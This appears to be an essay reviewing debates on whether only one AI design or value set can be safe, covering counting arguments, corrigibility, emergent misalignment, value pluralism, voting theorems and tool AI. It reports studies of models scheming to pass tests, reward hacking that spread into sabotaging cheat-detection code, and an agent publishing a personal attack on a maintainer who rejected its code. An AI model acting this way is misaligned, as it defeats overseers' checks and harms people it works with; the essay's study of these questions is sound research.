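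But helpfulness has no such advantage over other goals. A design that specifies "pursue helpfulness" takes more information to describe than one that pursues whatever goal is there at the start. An AI clever enough to scheme will also give the right answers in training whatever its goal is, because doing so gives it the chance to pursue that goal later, so training doesn't select for the helpful goal. Byrnes accepted that deception takes extra computation, which counts somewhat against it. He also agreed that counting gives negligible evidence of doom if AIs can't scheme in this way.

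Even if safe goals are extremely rare, tests that work can easily make a safe AI likely, but scheming can make the tests useless. Suppose that only one possible goal in a billion is safe, and that each test in training passes every AI with a safe goal and rejects half of the remaining dangerous ones. Thirty tests would raise the odds that an AI which passes them all is safe from one in a billion to about even, because 2³⁰ is about 1.07 billion. Ten more would raise them to about a thousand to one. But if every dangerous AI recognises the tests and passes them on purpose, the odds would still be one in a billion after a million tests.

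The disagreement is therefore about what training can detect and shape. The book compares training to natural selection. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* argues that animal breeding is a closer match, because developers choose what an AI trains on, as breeders choose their animals' surroundings. Christiano, who made the same comparison in 2022, thought that breeding people carefully for friendliness might plausibly fail only once their abilities were far beyond those of people today. Defenders of the counting argument reply that selection shapes only the traits it acts on. Tigers, for example, are bright orange because their prey can't tell orange from green, and they weren't selected to be hard for people to see.

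The sharpest criticism of the book came from Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), the founders of Mechanize, a company that builds training environments for AI. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, they quote the book's claim that a mature AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own". They object that natural selection can change only genes, which contain nothing that a person learns in life, whereas training adjusts every connection in a network. They think learning in the brain is closer to training than natural selection is. A child raised in a culture that condemns lending at interest will very probably condemn it too.

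Barnett and colleagues also object that the book's theory can explain away any good behaviour. One could say that most possible motives for bringing cookies to the office are sinister, but nobody should suspect a colleague of poisoning them without specific evidence. This is a fair reply to anyone who relies only on counting possible motives. It is less convincing for an AI far more capable than its developers, because we trust colleagues partly because we know a lot about human motives and a poisoner would probably be caught. Barnett and colleagues add that the misbehaviour the book lists, such as blackmail and antisemitism, is human and not alien. That may be true, but a very powerful AI with human motives can still be dangerous.

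### What rarity would prove

Suppose, despite these objections, that safe designs really are rare. How far would this support the claim that only one design is safe? Take n designs that each have a probability p of being safe, independently of one another. If at least one of them is safe, the probability that exactly one is safe is

np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ / (1 − (1 − p)ⁿ).

The table gives the results for ten designs.

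| Result | Each has a 10% chance | Each has a 1% chance |
|---|---|---|
| None is safe | 35% | 90% |
| Exactly one is safe | 39% | 9% |
| Two or more are safe | 26% | 0.4% |
| Exactly one is safe, if at least one is | 59% | 96% |
| A design named in advance is the only safe one, if at least one is | 6% | 10% |

The rarer safe designs are, the more likely it is that at most one of the ten is safe. The probability is 74% if each design has a 10% chance of being safe, and more than 99% if each has a 1% chance. But at 1%, most of that probability comes from cases in which no design is safe. Someone who names one design as the only safe one then has less than a 1% chance of being right. Even if we somehow knew that one of the ten was safe, that chance would be only about 10%, the same as from picking a design at random.

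To do better, an advocate needs evidence about the named design. If tests or theory raised its chance of being safe to 10% while the other nine stayed at 1%, there would be a 51% chance that it is the only safe design, given that at least one is safe. That improvement comes entirely from the evidence about the named design, not from the rarity of safe designs.

Even the support for "at most one" depends on the list being short. With 1,000 designs at 1% each, we should expect about ten safe ones, and the chance that exactly one is safe is below 0.1%. The result also depends on each design's safety being independent of the others'. If all ten designs rely on the same unproven fact about how training works, and on nothing else, then either all of them are safe or none is. Real designs share many assumptions, so "exactly one" is probably less likely than the table suggests.

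### Near misses and lower aims

The range of safe values may also be wider than the argument assumes. In a forum discussion about brain-like AI, one commenter pointed out that people don't have identical values, so "we are all near misses to each other". Yet most people live together without disaster. The commenter suspected that an AI would need only the morally relevant part of human values, which might be much easier to specify than the whole. We would rather leave out some human values, such as supreme ambition and loyalty to one's own tribe.

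This is a good objection to the idea that an AI must copy human values in full. The comparison with people is weaker, for two reasons. Yudkowsky and Soares say that people share a great many values without noticing, so two people who disagree about politics may still be much closer to each other than either is to an AI. People also limit one another's power. We don't know how a mind with values close to ours would behave without such limits, and the record of human dictators gives reason for concern.

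The same commenter proposed giving AI limited jobs and keeping the overall decisions for people, much as we make driving safer with speed limits instead of trying to make the fastest possible car safe. The commenter argued that a self-driving car doesn't need altruism, and that nobody wants one that goes where it guesses the passenger would like to go.

Someone replied in that discussion that competition would gradually remove the limits. A trading program makes more money if it acts within fractions of a second, too fast for a person to approve each trade, and armies have similar reasons to let weapons act by themselves. The commenter answered that trading programs have kept their off switches and automatic checks even as they became more independent. Both sides have a point, because rules can enforce a speed limit, but only if nearly everybody obeys them.

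The recent paper *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* accepts that alien motives would be dangerous in an AI that pursued long-term goals as hard as it could, and that even small flaws in human-like motives might be. But it denies that people need to build such an AI, at least while AI is at the intermediate levels of ability where it could help with safety research. On this view, these dangers apply only to one kind of design. Yudkowsky is still right in *AGI Ruin* that a weak AI won't stop someone else from building a dangerous one, but that doesn't settle how rare safe designs are for less demanding tasks.

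### A broad basin

Christiano proposed another way the target could be large. In his 2017 essay *Corrigibility*, he argued that designs which accept correction form a broad basin of attraction, so an AI that starts out only roughly corrigible tends to become more so. An AI that mostly wants to help its overseers stay in control has a reason to tell them about its own faults, because they would want to know. They can then fix those faults, which makes it a better helper. By contrast, an AI that simply pursues slightly wrong values has a reason to protect those values from correction.

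Suppose, as a rough model, that an AI's growing abilities make its faults 10% larger in each round of development, and correction then shrinks them by 30%. After ten rounds, the faults are about 7% of their original size. If correction shrinks them by just 5% each round, they end up about 55% larger than they started. So developers don't need a perfect start, but they need correction to shrink faults faster than growing abilities enlarge them. No one has measured either rate for superhuman AI.

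The main reply to Christiano is that an AI that starts out close to safe may not help people correct its remaining faults. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, an AI that lets people change what it will do has to accept some damage to its own ability to steer events, and that acceptance looks hard to maintain as the AI becomes more capable. An AI can report some faults, such as misunderstanding a user's taste in music, but it can't be relied on to report a tendency to hide its faults. People also still have to teach it the difference between informing its overseers and manipulating them, which is a question of values.

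If Christiano is right, many different starting points lead to safety, and nobody has to find a single correct value specification. Even if every safe AI must be corrigible, AIs with different goals, architectures and training could all meet that requirement.

### How trained values spread

A 2023 experiment by Langosco and colleagues gives some evidence about how training on a few situations affects behaviour in others. They trained an AI to collect a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the AI learned to go right instead of looking for the coin. When the researchers moved the coin in just a couple of percent of the training games, the AI learned to seek it. A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay noted that countless strange rules would also have fitted those games, but the AI learned the intended one. But a game-playing program can't scheme,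 so the experiment doesn't test Byrnes's version of the argument.

Training a language model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly in general, an effect called *emergent misalignment*. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security holes and did not tell the user. On eight selected questions unrelated to code, the trained model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, for example saying that AI should enslave people. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions. The effect disappeared when the training examples kept the same code but had the user ask for insecure code for a computer security class. The version published in *Nature* in January 2026 reported misaligned answers in as many as half of cases for some models.

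This looks like fragility, because a small, specialised set of examples damaged the model's behaviour across many subjects. But the result is also hard to explain with a simple counting argument, because the model moved towards something people recognise as villainy, rather than towards a random goal or a liking for insecure code alone. This suggests that training on human writing leaves a model with a few broad characters, and that further training moves it between them.

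In June 2025, OpenAI researchers reported that they had restored a model of this kind to normal with about 120 examples of good code. That fits Christiano's picture better than Yudkowsky's, except that the researchers already knew what was wrong and did the correcting themselves, so the model didn't have to volunteer anything.

In November 2025, Anthropic found that misbehaviour spread in the same way under more realistic conditions. Its researchers gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on real coding tasks where cheating was possible. Once the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in other ways. When asked to work on code for detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting reduced the wider misbehaviour by 75–90%, even though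 the model continued to cheat.

So the same behaviour in training can lead to different behaviour elsewhere, depending on how the model interprets it. This supports the barn example, since passing the test didn't determine what the model learned. But adding one sentence changed the result in the direction the researchers had predicted, which would be surprising if training selected goals at random from a vast space.

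## Testing the argument that AI needs one correct set of values

Even if developers could give an AI exactly the values they wanted, they would still have to decide which values those should be. According to the last main argument for uniqueness, moral questions have one correct set of answers, and only an AI that follows those answers can be safe.

Most of the debate is about whether well-informed people who reasoned clearly would all give the same answers to moral questions. Even if they would, it doesn't follow that an AI needs those answers to be safe. An AI that designs bridges under close supervision can be safe without any view on whether keeping promises matters more than making people happy.

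### Would ideal reasoners agree?

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues call the assumption of agreement the *Axiom of Rational Convergence* in *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing … quilt* (2025). Under this axiom, rational agents would settle on a single correct set of beliefs, values or plans if they had enough time, information and reasoning ability, and were free from bias and coercion. They think much alignment research depends on this idea, often without stating it. Most of them work at Google DeepMind, though they write for themselves.

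Leibo and colleagues compare the assumption of convergence to Euclid's axiom about parallel lines. Mathematicians who replaced that axiom got different geometries, which are just as consistent but describe curved surfaces instead of flat ones. Leibo and colleagues propose to drop the assumption of convergence in the same way and see what approach to AI safety results.

Critics doubt this argument for two main reasons. First, many disagreements survive more education, information and time to think. People disagree, for example, about whether a fair division gives everyone the same, gives most to those in need, rewards effort or respects social rank. Second, people can't easily tell which of their own moral rules matter, because a community may punish someone as severely for breaking a pointless rule as for breaking one that holds the community together.

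This evidence can't refute the axiom, because it is about real people and the axiom is about people in ideal conditions that nobody has observed. But it is a good reason not to base a safety plan on the axiom. Agreement also wouldn't prove that the agreed ethics was correct, since everyone might share the same mistake.

### Where CEV depends on agreement

Leibo and colleagues' main example is Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which would have an AI follow the wishes people would have if they were better informed. They see it as a case of what the blogger Scott Alexander calls "mistake theory", the view that people disagree because some of them have made errors. They prefer a version of "conflict theory", which holds that many disagreements come from different interests and ways of life and may never go away.

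CEV assumes less than the axiom does. It concerns only human wishes, and the AI would act only where those wishes overlap, so Yudkowsky treats how much people agree as an open question.

But CEV does need enough agreement for the AI to be useful. It also puts the wishes people would have after reflection above the wishes they have now. Suppose a community arranges its children's marriages, and the AI predicts that its members would give this up if they knew more. Under CEV, the predicted wish takes priority. Leibo and colleagues object to this step and fear that it could become coercive by dismissing the views of people who don't fit the chosen model of rationality.

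One commenter on a forum version of Leibo and colleagues' essay said they had misunderstood CEV, which acts where human values already cohere and doesn't impose coherence on anyone. Leibo and colleagues replied that somebody from a particular culture has to measure where values cohere, and that people from another culture may be unable to tell the result from coherence "out of nowhere". They accepted that this objection applies to every practical version of CEV rather than to the abstract idea, but added that the abstract idea does nothing until somebody puts it into practice.

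This is a serious objection to letting one team build CEV for everybody. It also applies to the alternative that Leibo and colleagues propose, because somebody has to decide which groups count as communities and what limits apply to all of them.

Another commenter suggested keeping something like CEV as a yardstick, by asking which outcome people would be happiest with in hindsight. Leibo and colleagues replied that people can't coordinate around something they will know only afterwards. But the commenter meant it for choosing between plans that people could coordinate on equally well, and the reply doesn't rule out that use.

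### The appropriateness framework

Leibo and colleagues want to replace the question "How do we align AI with human values?" with "How can we live together?" They borrow an image from the philosopher Richard Rorty, who compared moral progress to sewing a large quilt from many different patches. They think conventions, norms and institutions hold societies together, rather than shared basic values. For example, members of opposing parties can pass a law together as long as they all follow the rules of the legislature.

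Their proposal is called the *appropriateness framework* because it judges an AI by whether its behaviour suits the setting. A mildly offensive joke may be fine from an AI that helps to write comedy, but not from one that provides technical support. Leibo and colleagues argue that a single standard for both will be too strict for the comedy writer or too loose for the support desk. They put forward four principles:

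- **Contextual grounding:** the AI has information about its situation, such as the place, people's social roles and local customs.
- **Community customisation:** communities shape the rules for the AIs they use, within limits set by the wider society.
- **Continual adaptation:** the AI keeps learning from people's approval and disapproval after its release.
- **Polycentric governance:** users, app developers, platforms and regulators share authority over the AI, each with a defined role.

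The first principle has a drawback, because much of the information that describes a person's situation is private. Leibo and colleagues therefore want to pair it with strong privacy protection, such as processing data on the user's own device.

A commenter who expected superhuman AI before 2028 objected that if people are about to lose control, they need an AI they can trust with their lives, and teaching chatbots to be polite in different settings won't provide one. Leibo and colleagues answered that rudeness is only today's most common example of inappropriate behaviour. They argued that the same kind of failure will do far more harm as people give AIs more authority, and they expect lessons from governing chatbots to apply then too.

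That answer works only while people can still correct the AI. The framework relies on social sanctions, and an AI that nobody can punish or switch off has no need to respond to them. Leibo and colleagues recognise the problem and call for decentralised feedback that grows stronger when an AI tries to manipulate it, but they leave open how to achieve this. They also want to prevent any one system or group from gaining overwhelming power, which would help if enough others remained strong and willing to resist. One commenter observed that making an AI follow human norms when nobody can sanction it isn't very different from giving it a bare minimum of human values, such as not killing people.

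The commenter also called some practices "moral atrocities full stop" and would resist them even if a community considered them essential to its culture. Leibo and colleagues partly anticipate this objection. They accept widely held condemnations of extreme acts such as war crimes, but as practical rules that protect coexistence rather than as timeless truths. Their framework therefore also excludes some values, and people who hold those values will not find it neutral.

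Some commenters also doubted that the field assumes a single correct morality. They said most alignment researchers want to match an AI's goals to human goals, not to discover an objective morality. Leibo and colleagues replied that researchers may treat the two aims as the same without noticing.

There is some evidence that researchers are vague about what values are and whose values AI should follow. For *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers on aligning AI with values, published up to 2024. They found that 79% did not define or describe values, 82% used preferences as a stand-in for them, and 91% did not name any group whose values the AI should follow. But they agreed with each other only 54% of the time when judging whether a paper treated value as one thing or many. The survey is therefore much better evidence of how often researchers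 leave these questions open than of how many assume a single answer.

### Fair principles instead of true ones

Gabriel also argues against basing AI on one moral theory, but his argument doesn't require rejecting moral truth. He distinguishes two aims. *Minimalist* alignment ties an AI to some plausible set of human values and avoids unsafe outcomes. *Maximalist* alignment matches the AI to the correct or best set of values for a whole society or the world. Many different sets of values could satisfy the minimalist aim, so only someone with the maximalist aim has reason to look for a single correct one.

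Gabriel thinks people may eventually need to go beyond minimalist alignment, but he gives two reasons not to look for the true moral theory and build it into AI. First, no theory we have now is likely to be the whole truth, because each leading candidate has implausible consequences in some cases or leaves too much undecided. Second, even people who had found the true theory could not convince everyone else by evidence and reason alone. An AI built on it would impose their values on people who reasonably disagreed, which Gabriel regards as a form of domination. He therefore looks for principles that people with different beliefs could accept as fair, and considers three ways to find them.

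One approach is to build on what people already agree about, such as human rights. A Muslim, a Confucian and a secular liberal may all oppose torture for different reasons. But people agree much more about rights not to be harmed than about rights to goods and services, and rights not to be harmed give little guidance on what an AI should actively do. Gabriel also cites a review of 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines, which found that they converged on five principles, including fairness and privacy. But the guidelines differed on what the principles meant, and few came from Africa, Central Asia, or South and Central America.

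The second way is to ask what rules people would choose if they didn't know their own beliefs or place in society, a thought experiment John Rawls called the "veil of ignorance". Gabriel thinks they would want AI to be safe and would probably want people to keep some control over it. They might also insist that it benefit the world's worst-off people. The third way is to collect everyone's views and combine them fairly.

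These procedures could recommend different principles, so asking for a fair procedure doesn't guarantee a unique result either. In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) argues that people should expect to keep managing the disagreement instead of solving it once. He asks whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and with what trade-offs. A system that predicts crime from biased arrest records may suit the police who use it but harm residents of the neighbourhoods it sends them to, who have the least power to correct it. LaCroix concludes that institutions must let affected people contest such systems for as long as the systems are in use.

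### Why adding up views doesn't settle it

Adding up views sounds simple, but the result can depend on seemingly irrelevant details. Suppose five people rank three possible policies for an AI. Three rank them A, B, C, and two rank them B, C, A. In a *Borda count*, a policy gets one point for each policy that a person ranks below it:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points from three people (A, B, C) | 6 | 3 | 0 |
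| Points from two people (B, C, A) | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Total | 6 | 7 | 2 |

B wins. Without C, which all five people like less than B, A gets three points and B gets two, so A wins, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B.

*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026) cites research which found that reinforcement learning from human feedback implicitly uses a voting rule, the Borda count, when people judge answers by different standards that the training data don't record. Developers may therefore already be using a voting rule they never chose.

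Choosing between each pair of policies by majority vote avoids this problem but creates another. If three people rank the policies A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B, then two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Each policy loses to another, so there is no overall winner.

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule avoids all such problems. If there are at least three options and people may rank them in any order, no way of combining their rankings into one overall ranking always meets these conditions:

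- If everyone prefers one option to another, the overall ranking puts it higher.
- The overall order of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- No one person's ranking always decides the result.

*Beyond Arrow's Impossibility* (2026) applies this to AI agents that negotiate with one another and concludes that no procedure for their debates can guarantee a collectively fair outcome.

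Amartya Sen proved a related result about rights in 1970. Suppose an office has one health tracker, and an AI assistant must give it to Ana, to Ben or to nobody. Ana finds trackers intrusive. She would most like nobody to wear it, but would rather wear it herself than have Ben wear it. Ben likes trackers but thinks Ana needs one more, so he would most like Ana to have it, then himself, then nobody. Each has the right to accept or refuse the tracker when the alternative is that nobody gets it. Giving it to Ana violates her right to refuse, and giving it to nobody violates Ben's right to accept. Giving it to Ben respects both rights, but Ana and Ben would both rather Ana had it.

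Libert and colleagues go further and say that a single system cannot be fairly aligned with several stakeholders, a claim two of them argue for at length in separate work. If they are right, no value specification is fair to everyone, so nobody can defend one as the only right answer on grounds of fairness.

However, the theorems prove only that each rule fails in some possible cases. Libert and colleagues note that the conflict disappears when all stakeholders prefer the same option and every authority permits it. Arrow's theorem also assumes that people only rank options. It doesn't apply to rules that compare how strongly people feel, though somebody then has to make those comparisons. The same theorems apply to parliaments, and people still consider some voting systems much fairer than others. Giving each group its own AI helps only when the groups can make separate choices. Five towns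 on one river, for example, would still have to agree on how much water to release from the dam, even if each town had its own AI.

### Three ways for a model to be pluralistic

*Pluralistic alignment* means designing AI to serve people with differing values, rather than to follow one set of values. *Position: A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three forms. Suppose a user asks a model whether her widowed father should move in with her family or into a care home. Suppose also that in a national survey, 60% of people favoured his moving in, 30% favoured a care home, and 10% favoured his staying in his own home with paid help.

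An *Overton-pluralistic* model gives all the reasonable answers. Its reply would describe the three options and the reasons people have for each. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of ideas the public finds acceptable. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if there is some evidence for it or a significant part of the population would agree with it.

A *steerably pluralistic* model answers from a perspective that someone chooses. If the user asks for advice from a tradition that stresses duty to parents, the model might recommend that her father move in with her. If she asks for a view that puts his independence first, it might recommend paid help at home.

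A *distributionally pluralistic* model gives each answer as often as the population does. If 1,000 people asked the question, about 600 would hear that the father should move in, 300 about a care home, and 100 about paid help. Such a model is useful for predicting a survey, but it would give a daughter who needs advice an answer picked by chance.

One model can't always do all of this. If every reply covers all three options, the model can't also give single recommendations in the ratio 60:30:10. Each form also requires someone to make a choice. For an Overton-pluralistic model, someone must decide which answers are reasonable, and a careless choice can make a fringe view look as well supported as a sound one. For a steerable model, someone must decide which perspectives to allow. For a distributional model, someone must choose a target population, and the model will repeat that population's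 harmful opinions in proportion to how common they are.

Sorensen and colleagues also tested whether alignment training made models less representative. They compared models' answers to survey questions with those of people in several countries, using Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero when two sets of answers are distributed identically. For the version of Google's Gemma they tested, alignment training increased the distance to Americans' answers from 0.36 to 0.52, and to Japanese people's answers from 0.33 to 0.51. The distance between Americans' and Japanese people's answers was only 0.26. Nearly all the other models also moved further from people's answers.

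They suggested that this happens because learning to predict text gives a model an incentive to produce each answer about as often as people write it, while training it to produce preferred answers removes that incentive. But the study tested models that are now several generations old and measured only distributional pluralism, so it doesn't show how well current models present a range of views.

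Newer research has trained models specifically to do that. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) compared such training with instructing a model to give a range of views, and with Modular Pluralism, an earlier method that combines a large model with smaller ones trained on particular communities. The new training produced answers that covered more perspectives, and covered them more accurately, than either alternative.

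Another AI model judged the answers, and the scores depended heavily on which model was the judge. On one measure, with the same threshold, Modular Pluralism scored 31.4 with one judge and 60.3 with another. The new method did better with every judge, so its lead is more trustworthy than any particular score.

Even a reliable judge can only check for views that somebody has collected. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) compares several new tests of pluralism. For example, OvertonBench relies on people's answers about which perspectives are acceptable, while another test draws its views from public online discussions. Each test measures coverage only of the viewpoints its collection method can reveal. If the survey about the widowed father didn't include paid help as an answer, a model that failed to mention it could still get full marks.

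Libert and colleagues ran a more basic test of whether a model makes the same moral choice when the wording changes but the situation does not. In one scenario, an AI agent detects a chemical leak. Its instructions are to wait for legal review, but there are signs that waiting will cause serious harm. The researchers didn't treat either choice as correct. They wrote the scenario in five ways, each with five levels of harm, and tested nine leading models on it and two other scenarios, with 10,500 trials per model.

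No model behaved consistently across all three scenarios. In the most extreme case, rewording alone took a model from almost never taking a given action to nearly always taking it, a change of 99 percentage points. Libert and colleagues go too far in concluding that such agents may not yet be the kind of thing that people can meaningfully align, because they deliberately used dilemmas with two defensible answers, where small influences are most likely to tip the choice. But a community that customises an AI to its own values needs the AI to apply them however a user phrases a request, and this experiment gives good reason to check that it does.

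### The case for a fixed floor

Pluralism also has critics who think it gives too much weight to what people happen to believe. In *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, Kazeev and Phan (2026) agree that no single set of preferences represents humanity, but point out that AI companies publicly reject many widespread values. They cite estimates that about 30% of adults worldwide think physical punishment is necessary to raise a child properly, and that 67 countries criminalise consensual same-sex relationships. An AI that reflected local opinion would have to endorse such views wherever they were common. Kazeev and Phan argue that representing every group's prejudices doesn't remove bias.

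They don't limit this to poor countries. In a survey they cite, 68% of Europeans agreed that bribery and connections are often the easiest way to get certain public services. An AI that helped people adapt to such a system would make the system harder to change, even though most people would prefer an honest system.

Kazeev and Phan propose a minimum standard that no community may lower. The AI should aim for competence, which means solving the user's actual problem, but it must stay factually accurate, honest and lawful. It may not break any of these limits to get a better result. For example, it may write a persuasive sales pitch but may not invent a customer's testimonial. It also may not exaggerate a treatment's benefits to make a patient more likely to take it. If it can't help within these limits, it should refuse.

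They allow a lot of pluralism above the floor. An AI should adapt its language and manners to the user, and respect real differences over trade-offs, such as economic growth against conservation, where no outside standard makes one side correct. They think pluralism must stop where a value violates the floor.

One objection is that the floor itself comes from a particular culture. Kazeev and Phan concede that any defence of it belongs to some tradition, but they answer that each part of the floor has a standard outside people's preferences. Facts determine whether a statement is accurate, results determine whether advice is competent, and an AI's own estimates determine whether it is being honest. For law, the standard is whether officials apply rules predictably and impersonally, so the floor doesn't require obedience to every statute.

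This is a good answer for accuracy and honesty, but those standards don't exclude everything Kazeev and Phan want to exclude. Hitting a child at home is legal in more than 130 jurisdictions. An accurate and honest AI would tell a parent that hitting can harm the child's development. To advise against it, the AI must also treat the child's welfare as more important than obedience, which doesn't follow from the facts about harm alone. Competence doesn't supply this priority either, because Kazeev and Phan let the user's goal determine what counts as a good result. So their floor needs at least one more value, which they would have to defend as a value.

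The two sides agree on more than the titles of their papers suggest. Sorensen and colleagues allow safety restrictions when deciding which answers are reasonable, and Kazeev and Phan accept pluralism above the floor. They disagree about how much the floor should contain and whether developers should treat the floor or the pluralism above it as primary. The floor is a proposed necessary condition, and AIs with many different values could meet it.

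### Does safety need a definition of the good?

The researcher Tan Zhi-Xuan has argued that AI alignment draws on too narrow a range of philosophy. For example, alignment researchers tend to treat ethics as a matter of outcomes and neglect traditions based on duties or agreements. If developers must tell an AI what is good, this narrowness is a serious weakness because they may leave out something important.

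Another alignment researcher replied that nobody has to define the good. On this view, the technical task is to build an AI that does a specific job the way the person meant. Society then decides how to use such systems through markets, regulation and public pressure, as it does with other technologies. This avoids many of the philosophical problems.

Tan answered that an AI needs common sense to understand what people mean, and that common sense includes moral sense, so teaching it might be about as hard as defining the good. The other researcher gave two reasons to think it would be easier. First, children acquire common sense without a theory of ethics. Second, an AI that relies on common sense can tolerate more error because it doesn't push a definition of the good as far as it can. If an AI does push that far, a small mistake in the definition may be disastrous, which is the concern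 behind the claim that human values are fragile.

A third participant asked what such an AI would do if told to build the best spaceship it could. It might build an ordinary spaceship and stop, or it might turn the whole galaxy into spaceships, one sensible-looking step at a time. Common sense makes the AI safe only if the AI also uses it to decide when to stop.

I think the reply succeeds against the claim that a safe AI needs a complete and correct ethics. Safety still requires some value judgments, because an AI that does exactly what a murderer intends is dangerous, so someone must decide which tasks to forbid. But people who disagree about the good life can agree to forbid murder, as they do in criminal law.

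### Many values, one design

Pluralism about values is different from pluralism about designs. Someone can want AI to serve many sets of values but insist on one way of building it, or want AI to follow a single set of values but welcome many ways of building it. The table gives an example of each combination.

| | One way of building and checking AI | Several ways |
|---|---|---|
| One set of values | A single AI that pursues humanity's extrapolated wishes | Companies use different training and tests to meet the same floor |
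| Many sets of values | One base model that each community adapts | Communities use AIs with different architectures, each following local rules |

Leibo and colleagues, who reject a single set of values, allow for a common base model. Its provider would maintain the basic safety limits, while other developers adapted it to particular settings. A thousand communities could then each have a version with its own manners and rules. But if the base model's safety limits had a flaw, all the versions could fail together, and the variety in their values would not prevent it.

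Someone can also claim that a pluralistic specification is the only right one. The academic version of the quilt essay suggests that a decentralised collection of specialised AIs "would be better" than one universal system. The forum version is less cautious and says the solution "lies" in such a collection. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) adopts the same four principles for AI that actively helps people to flourish. It calls this agenda necessary, but presents it as an addition to existing safety work and doesn't claim it is the only way to make AI safe.

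Anyone who claimed that only pluralistic AI can be safe would need the same kind of evidence as anyone else who says there is only one way to make AI safe. They would have to explain, for example, why an AI that designs medicines under one fixed set of rules, and stops when its operators tell it to, must be unsafe. Disagreement about ethics wouldn't be enough to show that.

The choice of values and the choice of training method can still affect each other. Kazeev and Phan say that current technology could produce an AI with the values of a Silicon Valley techno-optimist, a degrowth environmentalist or a devout religious traditionalist, which suggests that one method can serve many values. Gabriel is more doubtful that developers can solve the technical problem first and load any values they like afterwards. Reinforcement learning trains an AI to maximise a reward, which fits moral theories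 in which the goal is to maximise something, such as happiness. It may be harder to train the same AI to respect a right however large the benefit of violating it. Developers who want an AI to work with many moral views may therefore have to plan for that when they choose a training method.

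## Looking for a second design that works

A second working design would refute the claim that only one design can make AI safe, however good the arguments for that claim looked. A pocket calculator doesn't count because, like Yudkowsky's sponge, it can't do the task in question. The second design must belong to a different class from the favoured one, be able to do the task, and come with evidence that it is safe at the level of ability the task requires.

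The claim that only an AI pursuing coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) can be safe when it is far more capable than people is hard to test. A well-behaved chatbot is not a counterexample because it isn't that capable, and nobody has an AI that is, on which to test a rival design. Today's systems can refute the broader claim that any useful AI must pursue CEV to be safe.

### The dispute over tool AI

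Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, made the best-known attempt to name a rival design. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) explained why GiveWell would not recommend donating to Yudkowsky's institute. One of his reasons was that the institute seemed to have ignored a whole class of designs, which he called tools.

Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. The user can follow it, change the settings or ignore it. An agent calculates which action would best achieve some aim, then carries it out. A tool does the same calculation but then shows people the action, its likely effects and the alternatives. Programmers who can separate an agent's two steps can replace the second, and Karnofsky thought they could do this with nearly all existing software. He saw no reason to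 expect a tool to deceive anyone, because neither calculating nor displaying the results involves trying to bring anything about.

He contrasted this with an agent whose builders believe its goals are Friendly. Even if 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the argument for its goals, he put the chance of disaster above 90%. He wrote that complex plans usually fail when people can't test them and learn from the results. A tool would let people run such tests before giving any set of goals to an agent.

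*Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (Yudkowsky, 2012) answers that the idea sounds safe only when described in English. A tool that can't examine every possible plan needs a rule for choosing which plans to show and how to explain them. If the rule is that the user should end up with accurate beliefs, the tool could make a harmful prediction that comes true because the user believes it. One commenter imagined a patient who asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The tool tells him he will certainly die soon, so he kills himself, and the disease is gone at no cost, as the tool predicted. If the rule is instead that the user should end up better off, the tool may say false things that lead the user to act in the way it rates as best.

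People also can't check many of the answers. The full explanation for a chess computer's recommended move is a tree of billions of possible continuations. If a tool recommends a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, biologists may have to trust it without checking. Yudkowsky concluded that building a tool would raise many of the same problems as building an agent, and that he would hire almost the same team for either.

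He wrote that tool AI "might be the right suggestion", but that it wasn't so obviously right that the institute had been negligent in not discussing it. Other people had found quite different solutions obvious. Ray Kurzweil, for example, wanted to merge people with machines. So neither man claimed in this exchange that only one design could be safe.

They also disagreed about what people would build. Karnofsky expected tools, since most software already worked that way. Yudkowsky pointed to cars that adjust their own fuel mix and trading programs that place orders within microseconds. In his view, programmers ask for human approval only when it is worth the trouble, which it usually isn't.

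### From tools to agents

Early chatbots fitted Karnofsky's picture quite well. They could discuss almost any subject without an explicit goal to pursue in the world, and they left the user to act on their answers. Developers then let the same models run commands, browse the web and spend money, because this made them more useful. The change required little more than the simple loop Hatfield-Dodds described.

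*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) mentions an agent that runs a profitable shop in an office, and OpenClaw, software that gives a personal agent broad permissions. It also reports that when a maintainer of matplotlib, a software library, rejected code from an OpenClaw agent, the agent published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind.

Yudkowsky was right that people would not keep AI in tool form when they could gain by letting it act, but that doesn't show that tools are unsafe. A second safe design would disprove the claim that only one design can work, even if developers abandoned it, though it could still be true that only one can survive competition.

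An experiment by Lynch and colleagues is better evidence about safety because it used AI models as tools. Each model acted as a judge that only read a transcript and returned a label. In all 18 transcripts, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, such as an instruction to help maintain a mass surveillance system. The judge had to say whether Claude had followed the instruction, and the right answer was always no.

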